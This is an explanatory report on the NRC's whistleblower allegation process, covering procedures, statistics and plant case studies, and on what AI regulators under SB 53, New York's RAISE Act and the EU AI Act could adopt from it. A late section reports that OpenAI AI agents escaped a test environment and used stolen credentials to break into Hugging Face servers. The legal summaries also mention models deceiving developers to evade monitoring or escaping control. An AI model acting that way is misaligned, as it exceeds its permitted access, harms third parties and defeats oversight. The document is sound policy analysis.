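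Her report about the sensor is already in the company's corrective action programme, but it counts as an allegation because she says the company failed to follow it up. She has to make the complaint about her demotion herself, because the NRC does not treat a claim of retaliation against a colleague as an allegation.

The inspector reports the allegation to his supervisor and the region's allegation coordinator, who tracks each case from receipt to closure. The inspector should send the coordinator a written account within five calendar days and keep no copy. The coordinator numbers the case and enters it in a database that staff cannot search by an alleger's name.

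The inspector, supervisor and coordinator first consider whether the allegation could involve an overriding safety issue, meaning an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. One badly set sensor out of four probably would not qualify, because the other three could still start the cooling system. If the technician had said all four were wrong, NRC managers could have called the plant at once and asked a review board to confirm their actions afterwards. In less urgent cases, staff generally wait until the board has met before testing an allegation or mentioning it to the company.

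The Allegation Review Board normally first meets within 30 calendar days of the NRC receiving the allegation. The board consists of a senior manager as chair, the coordinator and at least one other person from the office responsible for the case. An investigator and an NRC lawyer should also attend this meeting, because the technician has alleged wrongdoing and retaliation. The chair makes the final decisions, and the board must record its reasons.

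### Choosing how to investigate

The board decides separately what to do about each concern, and it can combine methods. It could send an inspector to look at the sensor, have engineers review the calculations, ask specialists at headquarters for help, or ask the licensee to investigate and report back. NRC policy favours asking the licensee, but the board would generally not do so in any of these circumstances:

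- The company would need details that could identify the alleger, and the alleger has not accepted that risk.
- The company could use what it learned from the request to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers, or against the people who would normally receive the request, so an independent and effective evaluation is unlikely.
- The information came from a federal or state agency that objects to the NRC passing it on.

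An overriding safety issue removes all four restrictions. In any other case, staff must make a reasonable effort to tell the alleger before writing to the company. The directive sets no fixed deadline for the company's answer.

If only two people work on the sensor, a letter about it would suggest that the technician had complained. The board could instead ask an inspector to check sensor settings during a routine visit. The inspector would not mention the complaint, because telling a company that an inspection stems from an allegation requires approval from the head of the region or headquarters office.

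The board would probably not ask the company about the false test records either, since the supervisor might hear of the inquiry and prepare a story. It would ask the Office of Investigations to open a case and rate its priority as high, normal or low. Technical staff should supply a draft notice of violation, so that the investigators know which rule someone may have broken. The investigators spend up to 90 days on a preliminary evaluation, then set an expected completion date if they continue. They can close a case early if the alleged conduct would not break any rule, and they can also consider their limited resources. If other NRC managers disagree with them, the dispute can go as high as the agency's executive director.

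If an accusation is as vague as the Peach Bottom letter, the board should first try to get more information from the alleger. It can also ask the investigators for an "assist to staff", a short inquiry that does not require a specific sign of wrongdoing.

The board and its lawyer decide whether the technician's account supports a reasonable inference that her demotion was retaliation. If it does, the NRC normally offers her mediation first. Its lawyers check any settlement for terms that unlawfully restrict her from raising safety concerns. If she declines mediation or it fails, and she still wants an investigation, the investigators take the case. If she does not reply to the offer, the board considers closing the case.

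The NRC can also act before retaliation occurs. If the technician had only feared a demotion and had agreed to let the NRC name her, officials could have warned the company's senior managers that they were monitoring the situation.

### When the NRC can reveal a name

To investigate the technician's demotion, the NRC has to name her to her employer, which could then guess who reported the sensor and the false records.

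In cases that do not involve retaliation, the NRC tries to keep an alleger's identity inside the agency. The directive allows it to reveal the name when:

- an overriding safety issue makes this necessary;
- a court or an NRC hearing body orders it;
- the NRC needs to inform Congress or another federal or state agency;
- the NRC needs the alleger's identity for a hearing on enforcement;
- investigators need to disclose it to pursue wrongdoing;
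- the Freedom of Information Act requires it;
- the alleger has acted in a way that defeats the purpose of protection, for example by going public;
- the alleger does not object, and disclosure is necessary to evaluate the allegation or support the NRC's mission.

The director of the responsible office must normally approve any disclosure the alleger has not agreed to, but investigators can decide for themselves in wrongdoing cases. Staff should tell the alleger what they have disclosed. Apart from these disclosures, the NRC neither confirms nor denies that someone is an alleger. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016) also prohibits staff from keeping a separate list that matches allegation numbers to names.

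Someone who will not speak on these terms can ask to become a confidential source. The NRC grants this status only when it needs the information or the circumstances are special, and never for a retaliation complaint. An official can grant it orally, but the source usually signs an agreement within two weeks. The extra protection matters most in an emergency, when an office director can approve the release of an ordinary alleger's name, but the commissioners must decide if a confidential source objects or staff cannot reach the source. NRC staff may also use plain envelopes and rental cars to avoid drawing attention to a source. Only the commissioners, the executive director or the head of investigations can revoke the status, and only in extreme cases, such as when a source has deliberately given false information.

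### Letters, closure and objections

The technician should receive an acknowledgement letter within 30 days that restates her concerns, so she can correct any misunderstanding. If the case is still open after six months, the board reviews it then and about every four months afterward. The board can skip these reviews if the only remaining questions are with investigators or the Department of Labor.

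To close the case, staff must reach a conclusion on each concern or record that they did not have enough information. Their closure letter explains what they found and, if they asked the company to investigate, how they checked its answer. If they find that the sensor setting was out of date but still safe, they should acknowledge that the technician had her facts right and explain why they found no inadequacy. If they plan to penalise the company for wrongdoing or retaliation, they normally cannot tell her the result until they have told the company.

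A security guard who raises a concern might learn much less. If the concern could expose a weakness at several sites, the closure letter repeats it but gives no details of the NRC's evaluation or conclusion.

The technician has no formal right to appeal outside the office that handled her case. If she writes back that the office's answer was wrong or incomplete, the board must meet again and decide whether to do more. She can take a complaint about NRC staff to the Inspector General, but a disagreement about whether the sensor is safe goes back to the board.

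| Step | Time allowed | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Send the allegation to a coordinator | 5 calendar days | Employee who received it |
| Respond to an overriding safety issue | Immediately | NRC managers |
| Hold the first board meeting | Normally 30 calendar days from receipt, or as soon as possible for an overriding safety issue | Allegation Review Board |
| Send an acknowledgement letter | Normally 30 calendar days from receipt | Coordinator or another official |
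| Complete the preliminary investigation | 90 days | Office of Investigations |
| File a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor | 180 days from the retaliation or notice of it | The worker |
| Review an old case | 6 months from receipt, then about every 4 months | Allegation Review Board |
| Send a status letter | At least every 180 days | Coordinator or another official |
| Assess open allegations that could affect a licensing decision | When possible, 30 working days before the licensee expects to be ready | Responsible office |
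| Reply to an alleger who disputes the outcome | Normally 30 days | Responsible office, after the board meets |

The directive sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. Staff should complete it "as promptly as resources allow" and before any licensing decision that depends on it.

### How many allegations the NRC substantiates

The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, users of radioactive material and their suppliers in 2024, compared with 268 in 2023. The total fell by almost half between 2015 and 2019, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Allegations Trends Report Shows Decrease in Number of Allegations* (2020). It began rising again in 2021. One allegation can contain several concerns, as the technician's does. In 2024 the number of concerns fell by 12 per cent, while the number of allegations fell by 3 per cent.

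The NRC substantiated 18 per cent of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024, down from 26 per cent in 2023. For users of radioactive material, such as hospitals and fuel factories, the figure fell from 56 to 39 per cent, with some concerns still open.

Retaliation was the most common subject. About 41 per cent of the reactor retaliation concerns in 2024 met the initial test for investigation, slightly more than the year before. By 30 April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns that workers raised in 2024, but only 26 per cent of those that met the test had closed. In 83 per cent of the closed cases, the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. The NRC offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and workers and employers agreed to it in eight cases.

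Delay is a weaker explanation for the 2020 results. When the NRC published that year's figures, it had substantiated none of the year's retaliation concerns, and only about 30 per cent were still open, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Allegations Trends Report Shows a Decrease in Number of Allegations* (2021). The other 70 per cent or so had closed without a finding of discrimination. They may have failed the initial test, been settled or proved unfounded, but the total does not distinguish between these outcomes.

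The number of retaliation investigations has since grown. NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for the 2025 fiscal year records 23 new ones, up from 19 the year before and ten in 2022. The office closed 62 investigations of all kinds, each within 12 months. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) points out that the office has stopped disclosing how many of its investigations substantiated wrongdoing. It also notes that the office opened an average of 40 retaliation investigations a year in the four years before the pandemic.

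The NRC does not appear to have published an allegation trends report for 2025, but it publishes tables for each site and says it updates them monthly. The site figures in NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* add up to roughly 740 allegations about power reactors from outside the agency between January 2022 and June 2026. About 80 of them were still open in June, according to NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

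The number that led to action against a company is less clear because the NRC has posted two conflicting tables for this period under the same title. One version of *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists about 130 allegations, and the other lists three, one each at Columbia, Hatch and Quad Cities. The longer version closely matches *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, an earlier NRC table of all substantiated allegations, so it is probably mistitled. If so, the NRC substantiated about one in five of the allegations it closed, but very few of those it substantiated led to a violation, an order or another formal response.

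### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

The share of allegations that the NRC substantiates depends both on how many are true and on how good the agency is at confirming the true ones. If the NRC never substantiates a false allegation, the relationship is:

substantiation rate = share that are true × chance of confirming a true one

The 18 per cent rate for 2024 could mean that 18 per cent of the allegations were true and the NRC confirmed them all. It could also mean that 36 per cent were true and the NRC confirmed half of them, or that 90 per cent were true and it confirmed one in five. The rate alone doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. A separate team could estimate how many true allegations the NRC misses by reinvestigating a random sample of closed cases.

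The rate can be low even if allegers are honest and investigators are competent. The NRC accepts allegations without evidence because it wants to hear from people who have seen only part of a problem, and many of these people will be mistaken. An anonymous caller may leave too little information to check. In retaliation cases, investigators have to establish a manager's motive, and a settlement or withdrawal can end a strong case before anyone makes a finding.

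A true allegation can also fail because of a poor inquiry, as the letter about sleeping guards at Peach Bottom did.

The substantiation rate can change from year to year depending on who reports concerns. In 2024, companies reported 48 per cent of the wrongdoing concerns, often after starting an internal investigation. The NRC is probably more likely to substantiate these than tips from outsiders. Companies reported a third fewer concerns than in 2023, which may explain part of the fall in the rate.

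### Complaint counts as a warning about a plant

The NRC also uses the number of allegations to decide where workers might be afraid to speak to their managers. For this purpose, it counts only allegations from current or former employees and contractors, and from anonymous allegers, whom it assumes work at the site. It then compares each site's count with the median for all operating sites. It looks more closely at a site with one reactor if the count exceeds 2.25 times the median. The threshold is 3 times the median for two reactors and 4.5 times for three. The NRC also adjusts for the size of the workforce, because larger workforces tend to produce more complaints.

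The median in 2024 was three, so a typical two-reactor site needed more than nine allegations to attract a review. If allegations arrived independently at an average of three a year, a site would exceed nine by chance about once in 900 years. But allegations are not independent, because one dispute can lead several people in a department to call the NRC. A high count is therefore good evidence that something has changed at a site, but the NRC still has to find out what changed.

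Two plants, St. Lucie in Florida and Quad Cities in Illinois, crossed the threshold in 2024. The table's figures for 2025 and 2026 cover all sources outside the NRC, so they include some complaints that the earlier figures leave out.

| | St. Lucie | Quad Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations from onsite sources, 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| Allegations from onsite sources, 2024 | 20 | 11 |
| Main subjects in 2024 | Chilling effect, mostly in the operations department | No strong pattern, but security was the most common |
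| People the NRC interviewed in 2024 | About 75 in operations and 12 in other departments | 179 across five departments |
| NRC's conclusion | Chilled work environment in operations | Adequate environment for raising concerns |
| Allegations from all outside sources, 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| Allegations from all outside sources, January to June 2026 | 2 | 1 |

At St. Lucie, the NRC's findings depended on whom it interviewed. In June 2024, inspectors spoke to 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns, although most were reluctant to use the company's internal concerns programme. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors. It found that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment, and that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern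 to their managers.

The NRC followed up in December 2024 and March 2025. On the second visit, inspectors interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems with the plant's safety culture. This makes it more likely that allegations fell in 2025 because conditions had improved, although workers may also have given up on complaining. The NRC closed all six of the plant's 2024 retaliation concerns without substantiating them, and a third of the workers who raised them had decided not to pursue them.

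The NRC says it typically issues a chilling effect letter when it finds a chilled workplace that needs correction, but it issued none in 2024. It has not publicly explained why St. Lucie did not receive one.

At Quad Cities, the same kind of increase led to a different conclusion. The only allegation of a chilled workplace was anonymous and too vague to evaluate. After interviews and focus groups with 179 people, inspectors judged that workers felt able to raise concerns. The NRC's account of the plant's four retaliation concerns is inconsistent. In one passage, two were still open and two had failed the initial test. In another, the NRC had investigated one without substantiating it, one had ended in a settlement, and one was open.

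High allegation counts have turned out to be harmless elsewhere too. One site produced nearly a quarter of all reactor allegations in 2021, but the NRC found that its workers were willing to raise concerns, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Trends Report Shows Increase in Allegations* (2022). The site was probably Vogtle in Georgia, where a large workforce was building two reactors and the NRC received 38 allegations from onsite sources. The same year, a social media post praising the allegation programme led to several more allegations about radioactive materials for sale online.

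Allegations at Millstone have also risen again, from four in 2010 to 11 in 2011 and 19 in 2012, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* shows eight each in 2025 at Columbia in Washington state and Palisades in Michigan. Both sites have one reactor, so eight would be enough to prompt a closer look if the median was three again. Palisades had received six more by the end of June 2026. Its owner was working to restart the plant after a shutdown, so the increase could reflect the extra work and staff.

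### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a reorganisation of the NRC, deadlines for reviewing reactors and a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, according to E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*. Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* explains that the order gave the NRC until February 2026 to propose the new rules and until November 2026 to finish them. The order's clearest effect on allegation work has come through the reorganisation, which the NRC announced on 4 February 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC also intended the changes to meet a second order, on reducing the federal workforce.

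The NRC planned to divide the Office of Enforcement's allegation staff between the Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector and the existing office for nuclear materials. It expected them to work more closely with the inspectors and licensing staff in their field, but the two groups could come to treat similar complaints differently.

Inspectors who suspect wrongdoing at a reactor and the investigators who decide whether to pursue it now both answer to the chief inspector. This could help them share information and settle disagreements, but it could also make the investigators less independent. There is no public evidence yet of either effect.

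The written procedure is out of date. The January 2024 directive still gives the director of enforcement several jobs, including appointing the Agency Allegation Advisor and approving any decision not to offer mediation in a retaliation case. No later edition appears to have replaced it. The NRC can change the procedure between editions by issuing a guidance memorandum, but does not appear to have published one that reassigns these duties.

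Cuts to inspections could affect allegation handling more than the NRC's new structure does. E&E News reported that NRC staff had recommended reducing inspections at nuclear power plants. Inspectors receive allegations, check them without revealing the source, and interview workers about whether they feel free to speak. With fewer inspection hours, review boards might have to rely more on companies' own inquiries.

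The NRC does not appear to have published figures for allegation work, so it is also unclear how many allegation coordinators, investigators or experienced inspectors it has lost. In the spring of 2026, its executive director, Mike King, said the agency was starting to advertise some jobs to outside applicants, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update*. He did not say how many of those jobs, if any, involved allegations.

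The available figures show no collapse in enforcement during 2025. The Office of Investigations shortened its average case by 18 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, despite having only a temporary budget for much of that year. The NRC took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025, compared with 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). But these results predate the reorganisation, and many of the enforcement actions probably arose from events in earlier years. The latest allegation tables end in June 2026, before the NRC had finished moving its staff.

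## What an AI regulator's intake office could copy, and what it could not

An employee of an AI company who discovers a danger in December 2026 can report it to several public bodies. The laws governing these channels deal mostly with what companies must report and how far they may punish employees. They contain much less about what officials must do after an employee contacts them, which is the subject of most of the NRC's allegation directive.

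An AI regulator could copy the NRC's practice of accepting allegations that do not involve a breach of any rule. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

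### Where an AI employee can report a danger

| Channel | Who receives a report | What the recipient must do | Does the source get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the problem | The Attorney General must publish yearly totals from 2027, but has no deadline for examining a report | Monthly updates from a large developer's internal channel, but the government does not have to reply |
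| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Review companies' incident reports; reviewing the public's is optional | Not required |
| The EU's whistleblower tool | The European AI Office | Keep the source's identity confidential; the tool's page gives no deadline | Progress updates through an anonymous inbox |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | The Department of Labor, for retaliation complaints | Not in force: federal protection was still a proposal in August 2026 | Not in force |

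The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in one of a few listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The listed ways include helping someone make a biological weapon and escaping its developer's control.

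An employee's protection depends on their job. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Other employees rely on California's older labour law, which protects them only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. Contractors generally have neither protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

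A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and share their reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An employee who calls the Attorney General's hotline is not guaranteed updates. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law.

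New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on protecting employees, so they must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022). The Institute for Law & AI notes that it can protect someone who reports a significant danger to a single person, while SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people.

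New York's new office must set up a way for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents. These are mostly events that have already caused harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a similar channel. Neither channel fits a report from an employee who thinks an incident is likely but has not seen one.

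The EU's channel is closer to the NRC's. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to companies that provide general-purpose AI models. They can report in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions, all anonymously. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) dates the launch to the end of November 2025 and says contractors and shareholders can use the tool. But users had no legal protection from retaliation under the AI Act until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Anyone without a professional connection has to use the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* instead, which requires a name and contact details and issues a reference number.

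The federal bill, as introduced in 2025, would mainly deal with retaliation. It would send workers' retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor, which already handles such complaints from nuclear workers. It would not create an office to investigate the dangers workers report.

### Getting a complaint to people who can judge it

Nobody has tested the NRC's procedures on complaints about AI, so any judgment about which would transfer is an inference from the nuclear cases.

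The easiest part to copy is the rule that all staff must forward an allegation to a coordinator within five days. At Millstone, nobody compared what the regional inspectors saw with the analysis at headquarters. AI complaints could scatter more widely, because the same concern might reach the Attorney General in California, the financial regulator in New York or the AI Office in Brussels. California's officials may pass employees' reports to other agencies but do not have to. New York's office must consider sending companies' incident reports to the state's Attorney General, who can sue a company for breaking its framework. The act does not mention forwarding other complaints.

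A rule for forwarding AI complaints between agencies would need a named coordinator in each agency and an agreement on who may learn the source's name. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the Institute for Law & AI found no requirement that the agencies receiving those reports keep the source confidential. If three agencies share a complaint under different confidentiality rules, the source has only the protection of the weakest rule.

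A review board with a deadline should reduce delays like Galatis's four-month wait to hear from an investigator, though the NRC already had such boards when he was waiting. A deadline also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Region I's board met promptly over the Peach Bottom letter and still sent the complaint to a company that the guards were afraid to talk to.

An AI board would need a member who can tell from a safety test's records whether the result supports the company's claims. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services both need access to such expertise. New York has a way to pay for it, since large developers must cover the new office's costs in proportional shares. The NRC is funded in a similar way, which has led to accusations that the agency is too close to its licensees.

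### Deciding what cannot wait

Region I took a reporter's vague mention of a video more seriously than the detailed letter about Peach Bottom's guards, despite the NRC's urgency test. An AI office could avoid this mistake by defining urgency by the possible harm instead of the quality of the evidence.

The criteria would have to be specific to AI. A complaint is more urgent if the public can already use the model, or if the company is about to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Once outsiders have copied the weights, the company can't take them back. A complaint that a model is working unmonitored inside the company could also be urgent, even if no customer has access.

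SB 53 requires companies to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which is a reasonable starting point for sorting complaints. Its definition of catastrophic risk would be a poor test, because an employee can rarely tell whether a fault might injure 40 people or 60. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly empowers the office that receives a complaint to stop a release.

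### Investigating without exposing the source

An AI regulator would need its own investigators for suspected wrongdoing, because it will face questions like the one about Northeast's incomplete 1993 event report, which the NRC did not settle until 1999. California and New York both forbid a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, but excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To apply that exception, investigators have to find out what the company's staff knew when they wrote the statements.

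Investigators would need the power to demand internal messages, test results and records of training runs. Software companies probably keep more of this evidence than Northeast did, but they can also delete it. A permanent duty to keep all such records for several years would avoid the need for an order to preserve the records of a particular test, which would alert the company to the complaint. SB 53 imposes a narrow duty of this kind by requiring developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years.

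The NRC's restrictions on asking a company to investigate matter more in AI, where a regulator may have few other ways to check a complaint. To avoid relying on an inquiry as thin as Exelon's at Peach Bottom, an AI regulator could copy two NRC rules. The first bars staff from asking the company to investigate if the people who would receive the request are the ones accused. The second requires staff to verify part of the company's answer by another means, for which an AI regulator would need direct access to the company's records or an outside evaluator who has it. With only a written summary from the company's lawyers, the regulator could verify about as little as Region I could after one telephone call to the plant.

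### Answering the source and watching the regulator

Feedback helps the investigators as well as the source. Through an anonymous inbox like the EU's, the NRC could have asked whoever wrote the Peach Bottom letter for the names he was able to supply. The inbox is better than the NRC's telephone calls and letters in this respect, and California and New York could adopt something similar without changing what their laws require of companies. They would still have to decide how much to tell a source about trade secrets or exploitable weaknesses, as the NRC does with security concerns.

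An AI regulator would also need an inspector general, since NRC staff might never have disclosed that they had known about Millstone's offloads. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not name anyone to hear a complaint that officials ignored a warning or leaked it to the company. Each state could assign this job to an existing auditor or inspector, who would need permission to read confidential company documents. The European Ombudsman already investigates maladministration by EU bodies, but it does not investigate whether a model is dangerous.

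Published counts are harder to adapt. The NRC now compares each plant's allegation count with the industry median to catch the kind of trend it missed before Millstone. California's Attorney General will publish only anonymised, combined figures, and only for reports from covered employees. If one company accounted for eight of 12 reports in a year, readers could not tell from the total.

But publishing the numbers by company could expose the people who made the reports. If the Attorney General announced receiving a single report about a small developer, the developer's managers might guess who had made it. The office could instead use the company figures privately to decide where to ask questions, and publish a company's number only once it was large enough to hide individuals.

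It would also help to compare these figures with the number of concerns employees raised inside each company, as NRC staff did at Millstone. Under SB 53, internal reports go to the company's directors but not to the state, so the Attorney General would need a new rule to get even the totals.

### A missing safety test

An invented case shows how these parts would work together. A large developer's published framework includes the sentence "Before release, we test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons." In March the company tests an early version of a model, then trains the model for another six weeks and releases it in May without repeating the test. An engineer who worked on the later training notices and thinks the company has broken its promise.

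She is not on the safety team, so she may not be a covered employee. She can still report the missing test as a violation of SB 53, because the law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. To be protected, she must reasonably believe that the company broke the law, but she would not lose that protection if the Attorney General later disagreed. Her complaint would not belong on the public form for critical safety incidents, because a missing test is not an incident.

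An office that followed the NRC's approach would first ask what could happen if she were right. The model is already public, so if it might help someone make a weapon, officials should ask for the test results at once. If the March version had performed far below any dangerous level, they could probably wait for the board.

The board would then divide the complaint between a technical reviewer and investigators. The reviewer would check whether the company tested the version it released, and whether the extra training could have changed the result. The investigators would look at what the company had published. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and if that summary implied that the test covered the May version, it may have been misleading.

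If only four people knew about the missing test, a letter asking about it would leave the company with four suspects. The office could instead ask for the dates and results of every safety test on the company's last five models. If 60 people had worked on those tests, the request would reveal much less about who had complained, although the company would need longer to answer it.

Whether the company broke its framework depends on the wording. The framework resembles a nuclear plant's licensing basis, because the company writes it and the government can then hold the company to it. The Final Safety Analysis Report for Millstone Unit 1, however, contained numbers that the NRC had reviewed and accepted. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a regulator to approve a framework before it takes effect. Three invented versions of the same promise show how much this matters:

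| Wording in the framework | What the engineer would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "We run the biological weapons test on the final version of every model before release." | No test record exists for the version released in May | A clear violation |
| "Before release, we test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons." | The May version counts as a new model | Arguable, because the company could call it an update of the model it tested in March |
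| "We conduct testing as appropriate to the level of risk." | No reasonable developer would have relied on the March test | Probably no violation |

The same thing happened to Galatis, whose claim about "abnormal" offloads failed while his claim about specific delay times succeeded. The company in the example could honestly defend the last version. Its staff may have considered the extra training and decided that it could not have added dangerous knowledge. The engineer might disagree, but the framework left that decision to the staff.

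A company can also change its promise, and neither state requires advance approval for any changes, as the NRC does for some. Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework for any reason, but must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days. If the company had changed its framework shortly before the May release, the engineer could complain about a broken promise and learn two weeks later that the company had withdrawn it before the release. Officials would need dated internal copies to establish which version applied, and a court might have to decide whether an unpublished change counts.

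Regulators could reduce these disputes by requiring frameworks to identify each test, the model version it covers and the changes that would require a new test. New York's law is slightly better suited to this than California's because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The New York office can also make rules and may consider requiring companies to publish more information.

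Even a clear violation would cost the company little. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. In New York, violations after the first can cost up to $3 million.

If the wording of the company's promise means that the company did not break it, the office should still tell the engineer that her facts were right, as the NRC does when it confirms an alleger's account but finds no violation. It could also tell the company that its promise meant less than readers would assume. That might do more for safety than a fine, but neither state's law requires it.

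### The dismissals at OpenAI

A recent dispute shows how hard the retaliation question could be. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

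OpenAI then dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had worked on it. When the news became public on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later it called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

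*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies to keep AI models easy to monitor. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The allegation against Wang was about access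 to an executive's email. She said the executive had given her access for recruiting, that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against someone who has caused it trouble. The NRC would ask whether the employees had engaged in protected activity, whether the managers responsible knew about it, and whether the activity contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI has not published the evidence needed to answer the third question.

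The first question is difficult too. SB 53 protects covered employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a danger. METR is none of these, so Korbak's conversations with it may not be protected, even though OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. Concerns the three raised with managers could be protected if they involved a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but their letter does not identify any such report. If they could show in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, a heavier burden than companies usually face in civil cases.

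The researchers also believed that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the risk of this approach. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the three researchers have an interest in how people see their case, so neither account establishes how OpenAI's remaining employees feel. At a nuclear plant, the NRC could interview the workforce and ask the company in writing how it was reassuring people, without first deciding whether the dismissals were lawful. SB 53 lets a judge consider the chilling effect on other covered employees before temporarily blocking a company's action, but only after someone sues.

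### No operating licence and no resident inspectors

The NRC gets much of its influence from the operating licence, which let it set conditions for restarting Millstone's reactors. The nearest equivalent in AI is New York's disclosure statement, which a large developer must file before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. But the statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer can file it without showing that a model is safe, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any fees the developer owes.

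The lack of a licence also makes complaints harder to resolve. Once the NRC had recorded what it accepted for Unit 1's fuel pool, an engineer could compare the plant with that record. AI developers choose most of their own tests and limits, so a complaint may reveal a danger that the company never promised to address. California protects covered employees who report such a danger if it is catastrophic, but the Attorney General may be unable to do much about it.

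AI companies have no counterpart to the NRC's resident inspectors either. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had voluntarily committed on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, according to Korbak and colleagues, who feared that OpenAI might use their own dismissals to justify abandoning the commitment.

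Evaluators with this access could help an intake office the way resident inspectors help the NRC. In the example of the missing test, an evaluator who regularly reviewed test records could check the May release without revealing that anyone had complained. Employees might also find it easier to talk to someone they saw every week than to call a hotline. For this to work, the law would have to protect employees' conversations with evaluators and require evaluators to forward safety complaints to the regulator. The OpenAI dispute suggests that a company's invitation is not enough to make such conversations safe.

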